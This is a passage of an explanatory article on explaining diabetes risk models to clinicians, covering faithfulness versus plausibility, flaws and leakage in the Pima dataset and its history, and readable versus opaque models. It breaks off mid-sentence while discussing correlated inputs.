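# Explaining diabetes risk models to clinicians: faithfulness, medical plausibility and trust

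## Diabetes risk models and two ways an explanation can be good

A diabetes risk model uses a few facts about a patient, such as age, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and blood glucose, to estimate the probability that the patient has diabetes or will develop it. Some models are short questionnaires that anyone can score by hand. Others are computer programs whose calculations are too complex for anyone to follow by reading them. Developers often attach an explanation to each of these programs' predictions, such as a bar chart of the measurements that raised the predicted risk or a sentence or two of reasons. The explanation is meant to help a doctor or nurse tell a sound prediction from a bad one.

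That hope depends on the explanation matching what the model computed. An explanation can make medical sense but misdescribe the calculation, or it can describe a poor calculation exactly. Anyone deciding whether a clinic may rely on such explanations has to distinguish these cases and know what the models are for.

### Screening, diagnosis and risk

Diabetes is a group of disorders in which the body uses too little glucose and produces too much, so glucose builds up in the blood. Type 2 diabetes accounts for 90–95% of cases. It often goes unnoticed for years, because glucose rises slowly and the early stages may cause no symptoms. Health services therefore screen people who feel well for the disease. Diagnosis is the further step of establishing that a particular person has it.

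The same three blood tests serve both purposes. Fasting glucose is the concentration in plasma after at least eight hours without calories. Two-hour glucose is the concentration two hours after the patient drinks 75 grams of glucose dissolved in water, a procedure known as an oral glucose tolerance test. HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, reflects exposure to glucose over the past two to three months. The American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee (2025), in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, sets these cut-offs for people who are not pregnant:

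| Test | Prediabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | 100–125 mg/dL (5.6–6.9 mmol/L) | 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) or more |
| Two-hour glucose | 140–199 mg/dL (7.8–11.0 mmol/L) | 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) or more |
| HbA1c | 5.7–6.4% (39–47 mmol/mol) | 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) or more |

Unless glucose is unmistakably high, a diagnosis of diabetes requires two abnormal results, either from different tests or from the same test on two occasions. For a patient with classic symptoms, such as constant thirst and unexplained weight loss, one random glucose result of 200 mg/dL or more is enough. The three tests identify somewhat different people, and the two-hour test finds more cases than the other two.

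The cut-offs divide a continuum. The committee cites a review of 16 cohort studies in which people with an HbA1c between 6.0% and 6.5% had a five-year diabetes risk of 25% to 50%, while those between 5.5% and 6.0% had a risk of 9% to 25%. "Prediabetes" therefore covers people with very different risks. A risk model can help tell them apart by combining the blood result with other facts about the patient. It can also help identify the people most worth testing before any blood is drawn.

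The American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Risk Test* (2023) has seven questions. Age and weight for height are each worth up to three points. The test adds one point each for being a man, having a parent or sibling with diabetes, having been diagnosed with high blood pressure, being physically inactive and, for women, having had diabetes in pregnancy. A woman of 52 who is 5 feet 4 inches tall, weighs 198 pounds and has high blood pressure, but is active, has no family history and has never had diabetes in pregnancy, scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. At 5 points, the association advises people to ask a doctor about further testing. A score like this is a readable model because a person can inspect the whole calculation.

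Behind the points lies a statistical model by Bang and colleagues (2009), in *Development and validation of a patient self-assessment score for diabetes risk*. They applied logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, to a national health survey of US adults. The outcome was undiagnosed diabetes, which they defined as a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more in someone not known to have the disease. A score of 5 or more selected 35% of people and caught 79% of those with undiagnosed diabetes, but only 10% of the people it selected had the condition. In round numbers, out of 1,000 adults the score flags 350. About 35 of them have undiagnosed diabetes, and another nine or so with the disease go unflagged. (The association later added the question about pregnancy, which was not part of the score when Bang and colleagues validated it.)

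The questionnaire estimates whether a person has diabetes now. Mainous, Diaz and Everett (2007) pointed out that most self-assessment scores do this, although people tend to assume that a "risk score" concerns the future. QDiabetes, a model that family doctors use in Britain, estimates the chance of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2017) describes the 2018 edition, which was built from the records of general practices in England. One version needs no blood test and helps a practice decide whom to test. Two others also use a blood test result, either fasting glucose or HbA1c. The same percentage therefore means different things in different models, and an explanation of it is ambiguous in the same way.

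### The Pima data

Much of the research on explaining diabetes predictions rests on one small public dataset. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it comes from a study of Native Americans of the Gila River Community in Arizona, often called Pima, which the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases began in the 1960s. *Using the ADAP Learning Algorithm to Forecast the Onset of Diabetes Mellitus* (Smith, Everhart and colleagues, 1988) tested an early neural network on part of the study's records. The dataset later spread through Kaggle, a website where developers share datasets. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* lists about ten types of algorithm that researchers have since tried on it.

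The file describes 768 women of Pima heritage, all aged 21 or over. For each woman, the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990) gives eight inputs:

- number of pregnancies
- two-hour glucose (mg/dL)
- diastolic blood pressure (mmHg), the lower of the two figures in a reading
- thickness of the skin fold over the triceps (mm)
- two-hour insulin
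- BMI
- the "diabetes pedigree function", a score for diabetes among relatives
- age

The ninth column holds the outcome, which is positive for 268 women and negative for 500. Smith and colleagues trained their network on 576 of the cases. On the remaining 192, it correctly identified 76% of the positive cases and 76% of the negative ones.

Smith and colleagues chose examinations at which the woman did not have diabetes and labelled her "positive" if she was diagnosed within five years, according to *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021). They left out examinations followed by a diagnosis within one year, because those cases might have been too easy to forecast. A model trained on the file therefore learns to forecast diabetes one to five years ahead, among the women of a single community where the disease is very common. The file also has faults, including blood pressures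 of zero, which are physically impossible according to the notes to *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the copy in the mlbench package for the programming language R.

### An invented model and patient

The gap between a convincing explanation and a correct one is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. The following model is invented for teaching, and so is its patient. The model estimates the risk of developing diabetes:

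log-odds = −3
+ 1.6 if two-hour glucose is at least 140 mg/dL
+ 0.6 if BMI is at least 30
+ 0.8 if both are true

The clinic also records diastolic blood pressure, but the formula has no term for it.

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Statisticians like this scale because it has no upper or lower limit: a model can keep adding terms without ever producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. Adding a term to the log-odds multiplies the odds. The 1.6 for glucose, for instance, multiplies them by about five. To get back to a probability, one computes

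risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Log-odds of 0 mean odds of 1, or a risk of 50%. Log-odds of −3 mean odds of about 0.05, or a risk of 4.7%.

The patient has a two-hour glucose of 160 mg/dL, a BMI of 34 and a diastolic pressure of 92 mmHg. Her log-odds are −3 + 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 0, so her risk is 50%. With every value normal it would be 4.7%. The formula can produce only four different answers:

| | BMI under 30 | BMI 30 or more |
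|---|---|---|
| Two-hour glucose under 140 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Two-hour glucose 140 or more | 19.8% | 50% |

Crossing the glucose threshold adds about 15 percentage points to the predicted risk for a woman with a BMI under 30 and about 42 points for a woman with a BMI above 30. So even in a model this simple, there is no single obvious answer to how much of her 50% risk comes from glucose. Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its share in one prediction, so each method needs a rule for deciding that share.

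By the committee's cut-offs, this patient has prediabetes, since her glucose of 160 lies between 140 and 199. The committee also counts blood pressure of 130/80 or more as hypertension, which is on its list of reasons to test an overweight adult for diabetes. A doctor looking at her chart would therefore expect her diastolic pressure of 92 to have played some part in the prediction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

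Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. An explanation can have either property without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for programs that process language and complained that researchers kept confusing the two.

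Suppose the doctor asks why the patient's figure is 50%. One answer is that the patient's two-hour glucose is above 140, her BMI is above 30, and the formula adds extra for the combination. This explanation is faithful because it matches the formula term by term. It is also plausible because high glucose and obesity are familiar risk factors.

Another answer, that her glucose, weight and raised blood pressure together produced the result, is plausible but unfaithful. Many doctors would prefer it. It covers everything abnormal on the chart, and Bang and colleagues found a history of hypertension associated with undiagnosed diabetes. But her risk would still come out at exactly 50% if her diastolic pressure were 70.

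A faithful explanation can sound wrong. In the formula, a two-hour glucose of 141 adds as much to the risk as one of 199, even though 199 is only one unit below the threshold for diabetes. A doctor will rightly object, because according to *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, risk rises continuously with glucose, and disproportionately towards the top of the range. The fault is in the model, and the doctor could find it only because the explanation was accurate.

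An explanation might also be neither faithful nor medically plausible. If the doctor read that a diastolic pressure of 92 had lowered the patient's risk, the explanation would misrepresent the formula and contradict medical knowledge. It would probably do little harm, since few doctors would believe it.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagined a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the program's actual reasoning. They suggested that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case in that setting. Similarly, a doctor who is wrongly told that blood pressure went into the 50% risk estimate has no reason to allow for it herself, so it is left out altogether. Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar likewise warn in their systematic review, *Evaluating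 Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, that plausible but misleading explanations can hide a model's use of irrelevant inputs and lead people to rely on it too much.

A clinician's approval is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users make better decisions with the highlights because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights contain no information about how the program reached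 any answer.

They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always fail for some input. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. For example, an explanation of the invented model could list 1.6 for glucose and 0.6 for BMI but leave out the joint term. It would be exact for every woman with at most one of the two, but it would give the patient here a risk of 31% instead of 50%.

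Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) applied both terms to biomedicine in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*. They regard faithfulness as a requirement there and plausibility as important but not essential. That ranking seems right for deciding whether to trust a model, although a doctor will get little use out of an accurate explanation she cannot understand.

### Three meanings of "why"

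Rizzo and colleagues also divide an explanation into the evidence from the model and the meaning a person gives it. A correct number can mislead someone who takes it as the answer to a different question. For example, "why is this patient at 50%?" has at least three possible meanings.

The doctor may want to know what the model used, which for the invented patient was glucose, BMI and their combination. Faithfulness is a standard only for answers to this question.

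She may instead be asking what predicts diabetes in the data, among patients like this one. Blood pressure can be part of that answer even though the formula doesn't include it. A model may leave out a real predictor because another input carries much the same information, or because its developers never tried it. Rizzo and colleagues make a similar distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data. They argue that common attribution methods give some insight into how a model reaches its predictions, but often don't explain the data adequately, because that also requires knowing who collected the data, from whom and with what biases. For example, patterns in the Pima file describe women from one Arizona community.

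A clinician may also want to know what would change a patient's outcome. This is a causal question, and a model's predictors are not necessarily causes. QDiabetes includes treated hypertension as a risk factor, which Hippisley-Cox and Coupland define as a diagnosis of hypertension together with a current prescription for it. If a patient stopped treatment and her prescription ended, her calculated risk would fall, but no doctor would recommend stopping treatment for that reason.

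Evidence on what changes outcomes comes from trials. According to the committee, trials have shown that interventions can prevent type 2 diabetes mainly in people whose two-hour glucose is in the prediabetes range. They have not shown this for people whose prediabetes appears only in the fasting glucose, or for people identified by HbA1c. The invented patient has a two-hour glucose of 160, so she belongs to the group in which prevention has worked. That trial evidence, not the formula, is a good reason to offer her help with diet, exercise and weight. The formula gives a risk of 19.8% for a woman with the same glucose and a BMI under 30, but it cannot show whether this patient's own risk would fall that far if she lost the weight.

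## Checking the data and the outcome before any explanation

A faithful explanation covers only the step from a patient's recorded values to the model's output, so it cannot reveal that a recorded value was wrong. Suppose nobody entered the invented patient's two-hour glucose, and the computer stored a 0. The formula treats 0 as a value under 140, so it gives this woman, whose BMI is 34, a risk of 8.3% instead of 50%. A faithful explanation would be that her obesity raises her risk but her glucose is below the threshold, which most doctors would find sensible. This plausible medical reason makes the mistake harder to notice than a bare 0 on a form.

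Faults in the training records do wider damage, because they can affect every patient's prediction. No explanation method corrects these faults, so somebody has to check the records first.

### Zeros that stand for missing values

According to the notes with the mlbench copy of the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases file, zeros stand for missing values in five of the eight Pima inputs: glucose, blood pressure, skinfold, insulin and BMI. The corrected version in the same package marks them as missing. Another copy for R, *pima_diabetes*, does the same but keeps the zeros in the pregnancies column, where zero is a real value. The original documentation nonetheless lists no missing values, and its averages include the zeros.

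The gaps are largest for insulin and skinfold. *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives separate percentiles for patients with and without diabetes in a Kaggle file with the same eight inputs. These percentiles show roughly how common the zeros are. For instance, if the 25th percentile is 0, at least about a quarter of the values are 0.

| Input | Zeros, patients without diabetes | Zeros, patients with diabetes |
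|---|---|---|
| Glucose | under 5% | under 5% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | under 5% | 5–25% |
| Skinfold | 25–50% | 25–50% |
| Insulin | 25–50% | 50–75% |
| BMI | under 5% | under 5% |

The average insulin in the diabetes group is 102, but at least half of those values are zeros that stand for missing results, so the average among patients with a measured value must be at least 204. Zeros are also more common in the diabetes group, so a model that treats them as measurements can link very low insulin to diabetes when it has learned only which patients had no insulin result. A doctor might well accept that link, because a lack of insulin is a familiar feature of the disease.

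Shao and colleagues' Reflective Cognitive Architecture shows how such zeros get into written explanations. In this system, a language model reads a patient's values as text, predicts whether the patient has the disease and writes a short explanation. Its instructions include rules that it revised after earlier errors, a statistical summary of the data and two worked examples. In both worked examples for diabetes, skinfold and insulin are 0.

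The first example is a 62-year-old with a two-hour glucose of 135 and a BMI of 26.7, and the answer is "no diabetes". The explanation lists "low triceps skin fold thickness, low insulin level" among the reasons. The second is a 26-year-old with a glucose of 171 and a BMI of 43.6, and the answer is "diabetes". In this explanation, the zeros "suggest possible data anomalies", and the reasons given are glucose and BMI instead. So the language model gets one example that uses missing values, recorded as zeros, as evidence against diabetes and another that treats such zeros as likely errors.

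The statistical summary is meant to help the system spot bad values, and sometimes it does. For a cancer patient in another dataset, the system flagged a haemoglobin of 1350 as a probable data entry error because the average was about 118. This approach cannot catch the insulin zeros, because 0 is the median in the diabetes group and therefore looks statistically typical. Spotting such zeros requires knowing, for example, that a living person cannot have a skinfold of 0 mm.

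Developers usually fill in missing values, often with the median of the measured ones. This is defensible, but an explanation may then attribute part of a woman's predicted risk to her insulin level when nobody measured it. The display should mark such a value as filled in.

### Outcomes that leak into the inputs

Carelessly filling in missing values can cause leakage, which is a worse problem than the missing values. Leakage occurs when the data used to train or test a model includes information that nobody will have about a new patient. Leaked information about the outcome is the most damaging.

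In an invented file of 1,000 women, 350 develop diabetes. Insulin is missing for half of them and for half of the other women. The median measured value is 170 among the women who develop diabetes and 100 among the others, and the developer fills each gap with the median of the woman's own group. As a result, 175 women who develop diabetes have a filled-in value of exactly 170, and 325 women who don't have one of exactly 100. If few measured values equal 170 or 100, a model made of decision trees will find this pattern easily, because it can split a column at any point. It can then classify those 500 women almost perfectly. If it gets 76% of the other 500 right, its overall accuracy is about (500 + 380) / 1,000 = 88%.

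If the developer filled in missing values before setting some women aside for testing, the test will not expose the problem, because those women's records contain the same filled-in values that hint at the outcome. The model loses this advantage in a clinic, where a new patient's outcome is unknown and nobody can use it to choose between 170 and 100.

Suppose the developer now explains this model with SHAP, a family of methods that give each input a share in each prediction. Insulin will get a large share because the model depends heavily on it. The explanation is therefore faithful, and a clinician will find it plausible, but for half the women it describes the developer's rule for filling in missing insulin values.

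A jump in accuracy after preprocessing is a reason to look for this fault. OpenML's *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset* (2022) is a version of the Pima file that a user altered and shared. The user reports that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 78.57% on the original and 92.86% on the new version. These figures are consistent with a test on 154 women, a fifth of the file, with 121 classified correctly using the original and 143 using the new version. A lucky choice of test patients could explain a difference of a few percentage points, but is very unlikely to explain one of 14.

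The user does not explain how he or she filled the gaps, so leakage is only a possible cause of the jump. Counting the distinct non-zero insulin values in the original file would help test this. Filling the gaps with a single number adds at most one new value, whereas using a different number for each outcome can add two. The altered column has 187 distinct values, so a count of 185 in the original would rule out a single filling value.

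A high score doesn't prove leakage either. *Enhancing diabetes prediction* (Jaffar and Siddiqui, 2026) reports 93.2% accuracy on the Pima data. Using SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one patient, Jaffar and Siddiqui found that glucose, BMI and insulin were the most important inputs. Leakage through insulin could produce such a result, but their published methods don't show it, since they describe splitting the data before filling gaps with medians. Still, the two earlier accuracy figures they list for the Pima data are 78.5% and 82.1%, so the gain needs an explanation. Retraining the model without insulin would be a useful test. If a large share of the women have the same filled-in value, removing the column should reduce accuracy only slightly, and a steep fall would be suspicious.

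Leakage can also come from artificial patients. When a dataset has few people with the disease, developers often add artificial ones using SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique. It takes two similar real patients from the smaller group and creates a new one somewhere between them. From a woman with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 32 and another with 170 and 36, it might create one with 160 and 34.

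To balance the Pima file, a developer would add 232 artificial positive cases to the 268 real ones. If this happens before the test patients are set aside, some artificial cases in the training data will be near-copies of real cases in the test data, and nearly half of the positive test cases will be artificial. Netayawijit, Chansanam and Sorn-In (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction*, describe oversampling before the split as a frequent flaw that inflates results. They applied SMOTE only to the training part of each split, as did Jaffar and Siddiqui.

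Oversampling can distort the predicted risk even when the steps are done in the right order. Balancing the Pima data raises the odds of diabetes in the training set by a factor of 500 / 268, or about 1.87. For a woman with a true risk of 20%, a model trained on the balanced data would tend to raise the odds from 0.25 to about 0.47, a risk of 32%, unless the developer corrected for the change. The explanation would then divide among her features 12 percentage points that came from the balancing.

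Copied records cause similar problems. The pregnancy counts that Shao and colleagues list add up to 1,661 patients, more than twice the number in the Pima file, yet the share with diabetes is the same in both, 34.9%. Extra patients from another source would be unlikely to match that share so closely, so some rows may be copies. Splitting such a file at random could put the same woman in both the training and the test data. A quick search can find duplicate rows before the split.

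### When glucose both predicts and defines diabetes

An input can also overlap with the definition of the outcome, as two-hour glucose does in the Pima file. It is one of the eight inputs, and according to the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, a woman counted as positive if her two-hour glucose was at least 200 mg/dL at any survey examination, or if doctors found diabetes during routine care.

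Smith and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this circularity because their inputs came from an examination before the diagnosis. In the Kaggle file, 95% of the patients with diabetes had a glucose of about 193 or less, which fits that design. If the input and the diagnosis had come from the same visit, many more should have been at 200 or above.

A model of these data therefore does make a real forecast, but largely by predicting one glucose test from an earlier one. A woman meets the definition at 200, so one who starts at 190 needs a much smaller rise than one who starts at 100. Glucose would rank high in almost any accurate explanation of such a model, and that ranking is weak evidence that the model has learned anything else about the disease.

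One high result at a survey examination was also enough for a positive label, whereas the American Diabetes Association now normally requires two abnormal results. The survey criterion missed women whose two-hour glucose was below the diabetes range, even if their fasting glucose or HbA1c was within it, unless a doctor found the disease. Because a diagnosis could also come from routine care, women who saw doctors more often had more chances to be labelled positive.

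Later users have often overlooked the time gap. The OpenML user describes the task as predicting whether a patient has diabetes, and Shao and colleagues put the same question to their language model, which affects the explanations it gives. Their 26-year-old has a glucose of 171, which is in the prediabetes range by the cut-offs. If her record comes from the Pima study, as the matching inputs suggest, she did not have diabetes at that examination and developed it later. The written explanation nevertheless supports a present diagnosis, stating that her glucose "approaches the diabetes range". The explanation for the 62-year-old is that her results don't meet the criteria today, which leaves open whether she will develop diabetes over the next five years.

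Circularity is more serious when the inputs and the label may describe the same moment. Netayawijit and colleagues used 1,500 records from a different Kaggle file, whose inputs include blood glucose and HbA1c. Their best model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with diabetes than to one without it, so the model separated the two groups almost perfectly. But blood glucose and HbA1c are also used to diagnose diabetes, and if whoever created the file assigned the label from them, the model has only recovered the labelling rule.

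Netayawijit and colleagues call the data synthetic or derivative and did not verify their origin, so the reason for the high score remains unclear. They present the work as a proof of concept and warn against reading the results as clinical performance. Their figures also justify that caution. They report an accuracy of 96.91%, but say the model correctly classified 99.5% of patients with diabetes and 97.3% of the others. The three figures cannot all come from the same test, because accuracy is a weighted average of the other two and cannot be lower than both.

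The study's SHAP analysis ranked glucose first and BMI second, and the researchers asked endocrinologists to review whether the explanations were biologically plausible. Such a review can catch implausible explanations, but it cannot detect circularity, because a model that reproduces the diagnostic criteria will necessarily agree with the guidelines.

A better check is to retrain the model without the tests that define the disease and see how accurate it remains. Whether to leave those tests out permanently depends on the model's purpose. A clinic choosing whom to send for a blood test cannot use the result of that test as an input. If a patient's HbA1c is already known to be 6.8%, the clinic needs a confirmatory test more than it needs a model. A model that forecasts diabetes can use earlier blood results, provided that the label comes from a later date.

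### Whose records they are

Radin (2017), in *Digital Natives*, traced the history of the Pima file, which machine learning researchers tend to treat as a neutral test of algorithms. The Pima, who call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People, farmed for centuries with water from the Gila River. In the 1870s and 1880s, farmers upstream diverted the river. Famine followed, and the US government responded with canned and processed food. An anthropologist reported one case of diabetes in the community at the start of the twentieth century. By 1990, researchers described its rate of type 2 diabetes as the highest ever recorded in a geographically defined population. Yong (2015), in *Making Indigenous Peoples Equal Partners in Gene Research*, reports that more than half of adults in the community have the disease.

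The National Institutes of Health (NIH) discovered the high rate by chance in 1963, during a survey of rheumatoid arthritis. Two years later it began asking every resident aged five or over to come for an examination about every two years. It planned the study to last ten years but continued it for more than forty. According to Radin, the NIH first funded a large prevention programme there in 1996, and rates of diabetes and obesity had not visibly fallen by the turn of the century.

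Smith and colleagues digitized part of the study's handwritten records. In 1990 Vincent Sigillito, of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, gave the file to a public repository that graduate students at the University of California, Irvine had started. Researchers later used it outside medicine, including in work on algorithms to predict manhole fires in New York. David Aha, one of the repository's founders, told Radin that the file was popular because it was small and easy to handle. Its missing values also added to its appeal because they resembled the untidiness of real data.

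The community had no say in this reuse. Its 2009 ordinance on medical research states that earlier studies had not respected participants' dignity. The ordinance also requires researchers to tell the community's review board who will own the data and who will control its future use. A developer who picks the Pima file because it is free to download should know that the people it describes have since set such conditions on research.

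The origin of the records also affects what an explanation means. Many attribution methods explain a prediction by comparing the patient with a reference set of other patients or values. In the Pima file, 35% of the women are positive for diabetes. Suppose a model trained on it gives a woman elsewhere a risk of 20%. Relative to the Pima average, her values lowered her risk by 15 percentage points. But if only 5% of similar women at her own clinic develop diabetes, her predicted risk is four times the local average. Both comparisons can be correct, but a doctor who saw only the first might reassure a patient who needs attention. Only testing the model on local patients can show whether the 20% itself holds for her.

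The diabetes pedigree function is even harder to use in other settings. It combines the diabetes history of parents, grandparents, siblings, aunts, uncles and first cousins with how closely each is related to the patient. Shao and colleagues' instructions call it a "genetic diabetes score", although it contains no DNA data. Relatives on the reservation also shared the loss of the river and the change of diet, so an explanation that cites "genetic risk" presents all of this family history as biological. Radin notes that critics blame researchers' emphasis on genetics for making some community members feel that diabetes is unavoidable. Few clinics elsewhere could calculate the score from their own records, and the rest would have to substitute another number.

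## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

After checking the records, a developer has to choose between a readable model and an opaque one. A readable model needs no separate explanation. Opaque models include neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). They need a second method to explain each prediction, and somebody has to check that the explanation is faithful to the model.

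### How readable models produce a risk

A points score such as the Diabetes Risk Test is the easiest to check by hand, but rounding the weights can change the predicted risk. Suppose a developer turns the invented formula into a score in which each point adds 0.8 to the log-odds. High glucose adds two points (1.6), a BMI of 30 or more adds one (0.8 instead of 0.6), and having both adds one more (0.8). The invented patient then has four points and a risk of 55% instead of 50%. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that rounding a fitted model's weights tends to reduce accuracy. She describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches directly for the best small set of whole-number points.

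The invented formula is itself a logistic regression, with glucose and BMI cut into yes-or-no inputs. More often, a developer enters the measured values and the model multiplies each by a fixed weight. Another invented example is

log-odds = −8.5 + 0.03 × glucose + 0.1 × BMI.

For the same patient this gives −8.5 + 4.8 + 3.4 = −0.3, a risk of 43%. A clinician can see from the first weight that every extra 10 mg/dL of glucose adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.35. The effect is the same between 90 and 100 as between 180 and 190. If the real relationship is curved, or if glucose matters more in people with obesity, the model won't capture this unless the developer adds a term.

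A decision tree sorts patients by their answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. It estimates a patient's risk as the share of training patients with the same answers who had the outcome. A tree with two questions, one with a cut-off at a glucose of 140 and the other at a BMI of 30, could reproduce the four risks of the invented formula exactly. The clinician reads the patient's path through the questions. Trees handle combinations of inputs well, but the estimated risk jumps at each cut-off, and every further question leaves fewer training patients in each group.

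An explainable boosting machine has one curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the log-odds. It also has heat maps for a few pairs of inputs that matter in combination. These graphs are built from many shallow trees. Each tree uses only one input or one pair, so all the trees for glucose add up to a single glucose curve. To calculate a risk, one reads a number off each graph, adds the numbers to a baseline and converts the total to a probability. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the explanation of a single prediction exact because it lists the same numbers the model added.

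The zero line on these graphs is easy to misread. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used an early version of this type of model and shifted each curve so that it averaged zero over the training patients. Suppose a quarter of the women in the training data have a glucose of at least 140. The 1.6 in the invented formula then adds 0.4 on average, so the shifted graph shows −0.4 below the threshold and +1.2 at or above it. The baseline rises by 0.4, which keeps the predictions the same, but the +1.2 now compares the patient with the average woman in the data, not with a woman whose glucose is normal.

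### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues describe a case in which a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern. In the mid-1990s, a large US project compared machine learning methods for predicting death from pneumonia. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

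Another method in the project produced written rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the others. But if a model with this rule had been used to decide admissions, asthma would have counted as a reason to send a patient home without the treatment that had kept the risk low.

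The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, and a network might then have rated pregnancy as protective. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see and change that weight.

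Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the project's original researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected the same cause and proposed investigating these terms, then deleting or redrawing them if they were right. The heart rate graph revealed a fault in the records. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because hospitals had entered normal rates as 0. The additive model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

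A diabetes model could learn something similar. If a clinic sent everyone with a fasting glucose above 115 mg/dL to an effective prevention programme, its records might show fewer new cases just above 115 than just below.

The asthma pattern was noticed because it was shown faithfully and was medically implausible. A harmful pattern that matched medical expectations could have passed the same inspection. Deleting the asthma term does not fully repair the model either. The records could not show how asthma patients fare without intensive care, so any replacement weight is a judgement. Other inputs, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the pattern.

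In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) edited an explainable boosting machine that identifies people who have had a heart attack. At one cut-off, the model identified 89.0% of the men who had had one and 75.4% of the women. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other inputs carried information about sex. Changing the sex terms and also shifting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked equally well on an opaque boosted model, so reducing the gap did not require a readable model, although a readable one lets an outsider inspect every edit.

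### The argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation matching an opaque model everywhere would be a readable model and could replace the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which patients those are.

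An explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The blood pressure explanation for the invented patient fails in the same way.

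She also points out that users often have information that the model lacks. A doctor whose patient has just started taking steroids, which raise blood glucose, can see that a points score does not include steroid use and adjust for it. With an opaque model, the doctor may not know how much of the steroids' effect the prediction already includes.

Rudin's first argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A feature attribution only divides one prediction among the inputs, and it can be correct without containing enough information to rebuild the model. In practice, the common methods often estimate each input's share. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested these estimates on their explainable boosting machine, whose true ranking of inputs they could read directly. They scored agreement with that ranking on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.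 A sampling version of SHAP reached 0.87 with 500 samples, while LIME stayed at about 0.63 and got only about six of the top ten inputs right. Some of LIME's disagreement may arise because its coefficients measure something different from the average contributions used for the true ranking.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data like these, where each column has a clear meaning. Her theoretical reason is that a limited dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, so at least one of them is likely to be readable. She admits that finding it can take more computing, medical expertise and analyst time.

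She proposes a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker alternative would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A clinic can ask the seller for that figure without waiting for a law.

### When a readable model misleads

A readable calculation is of limited use if its inputs are hard to understand. The diabetes pedigree function in the Pima file is one number in a short list, but few clinicians could say what a value of 0.6 means. Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because many sets of weights can then give almost the same predictions. Suppose an invented dataset contains BMI and waist size, both rescaled so that they are nearly equal for every patient. These three models are then practically interchangeable:

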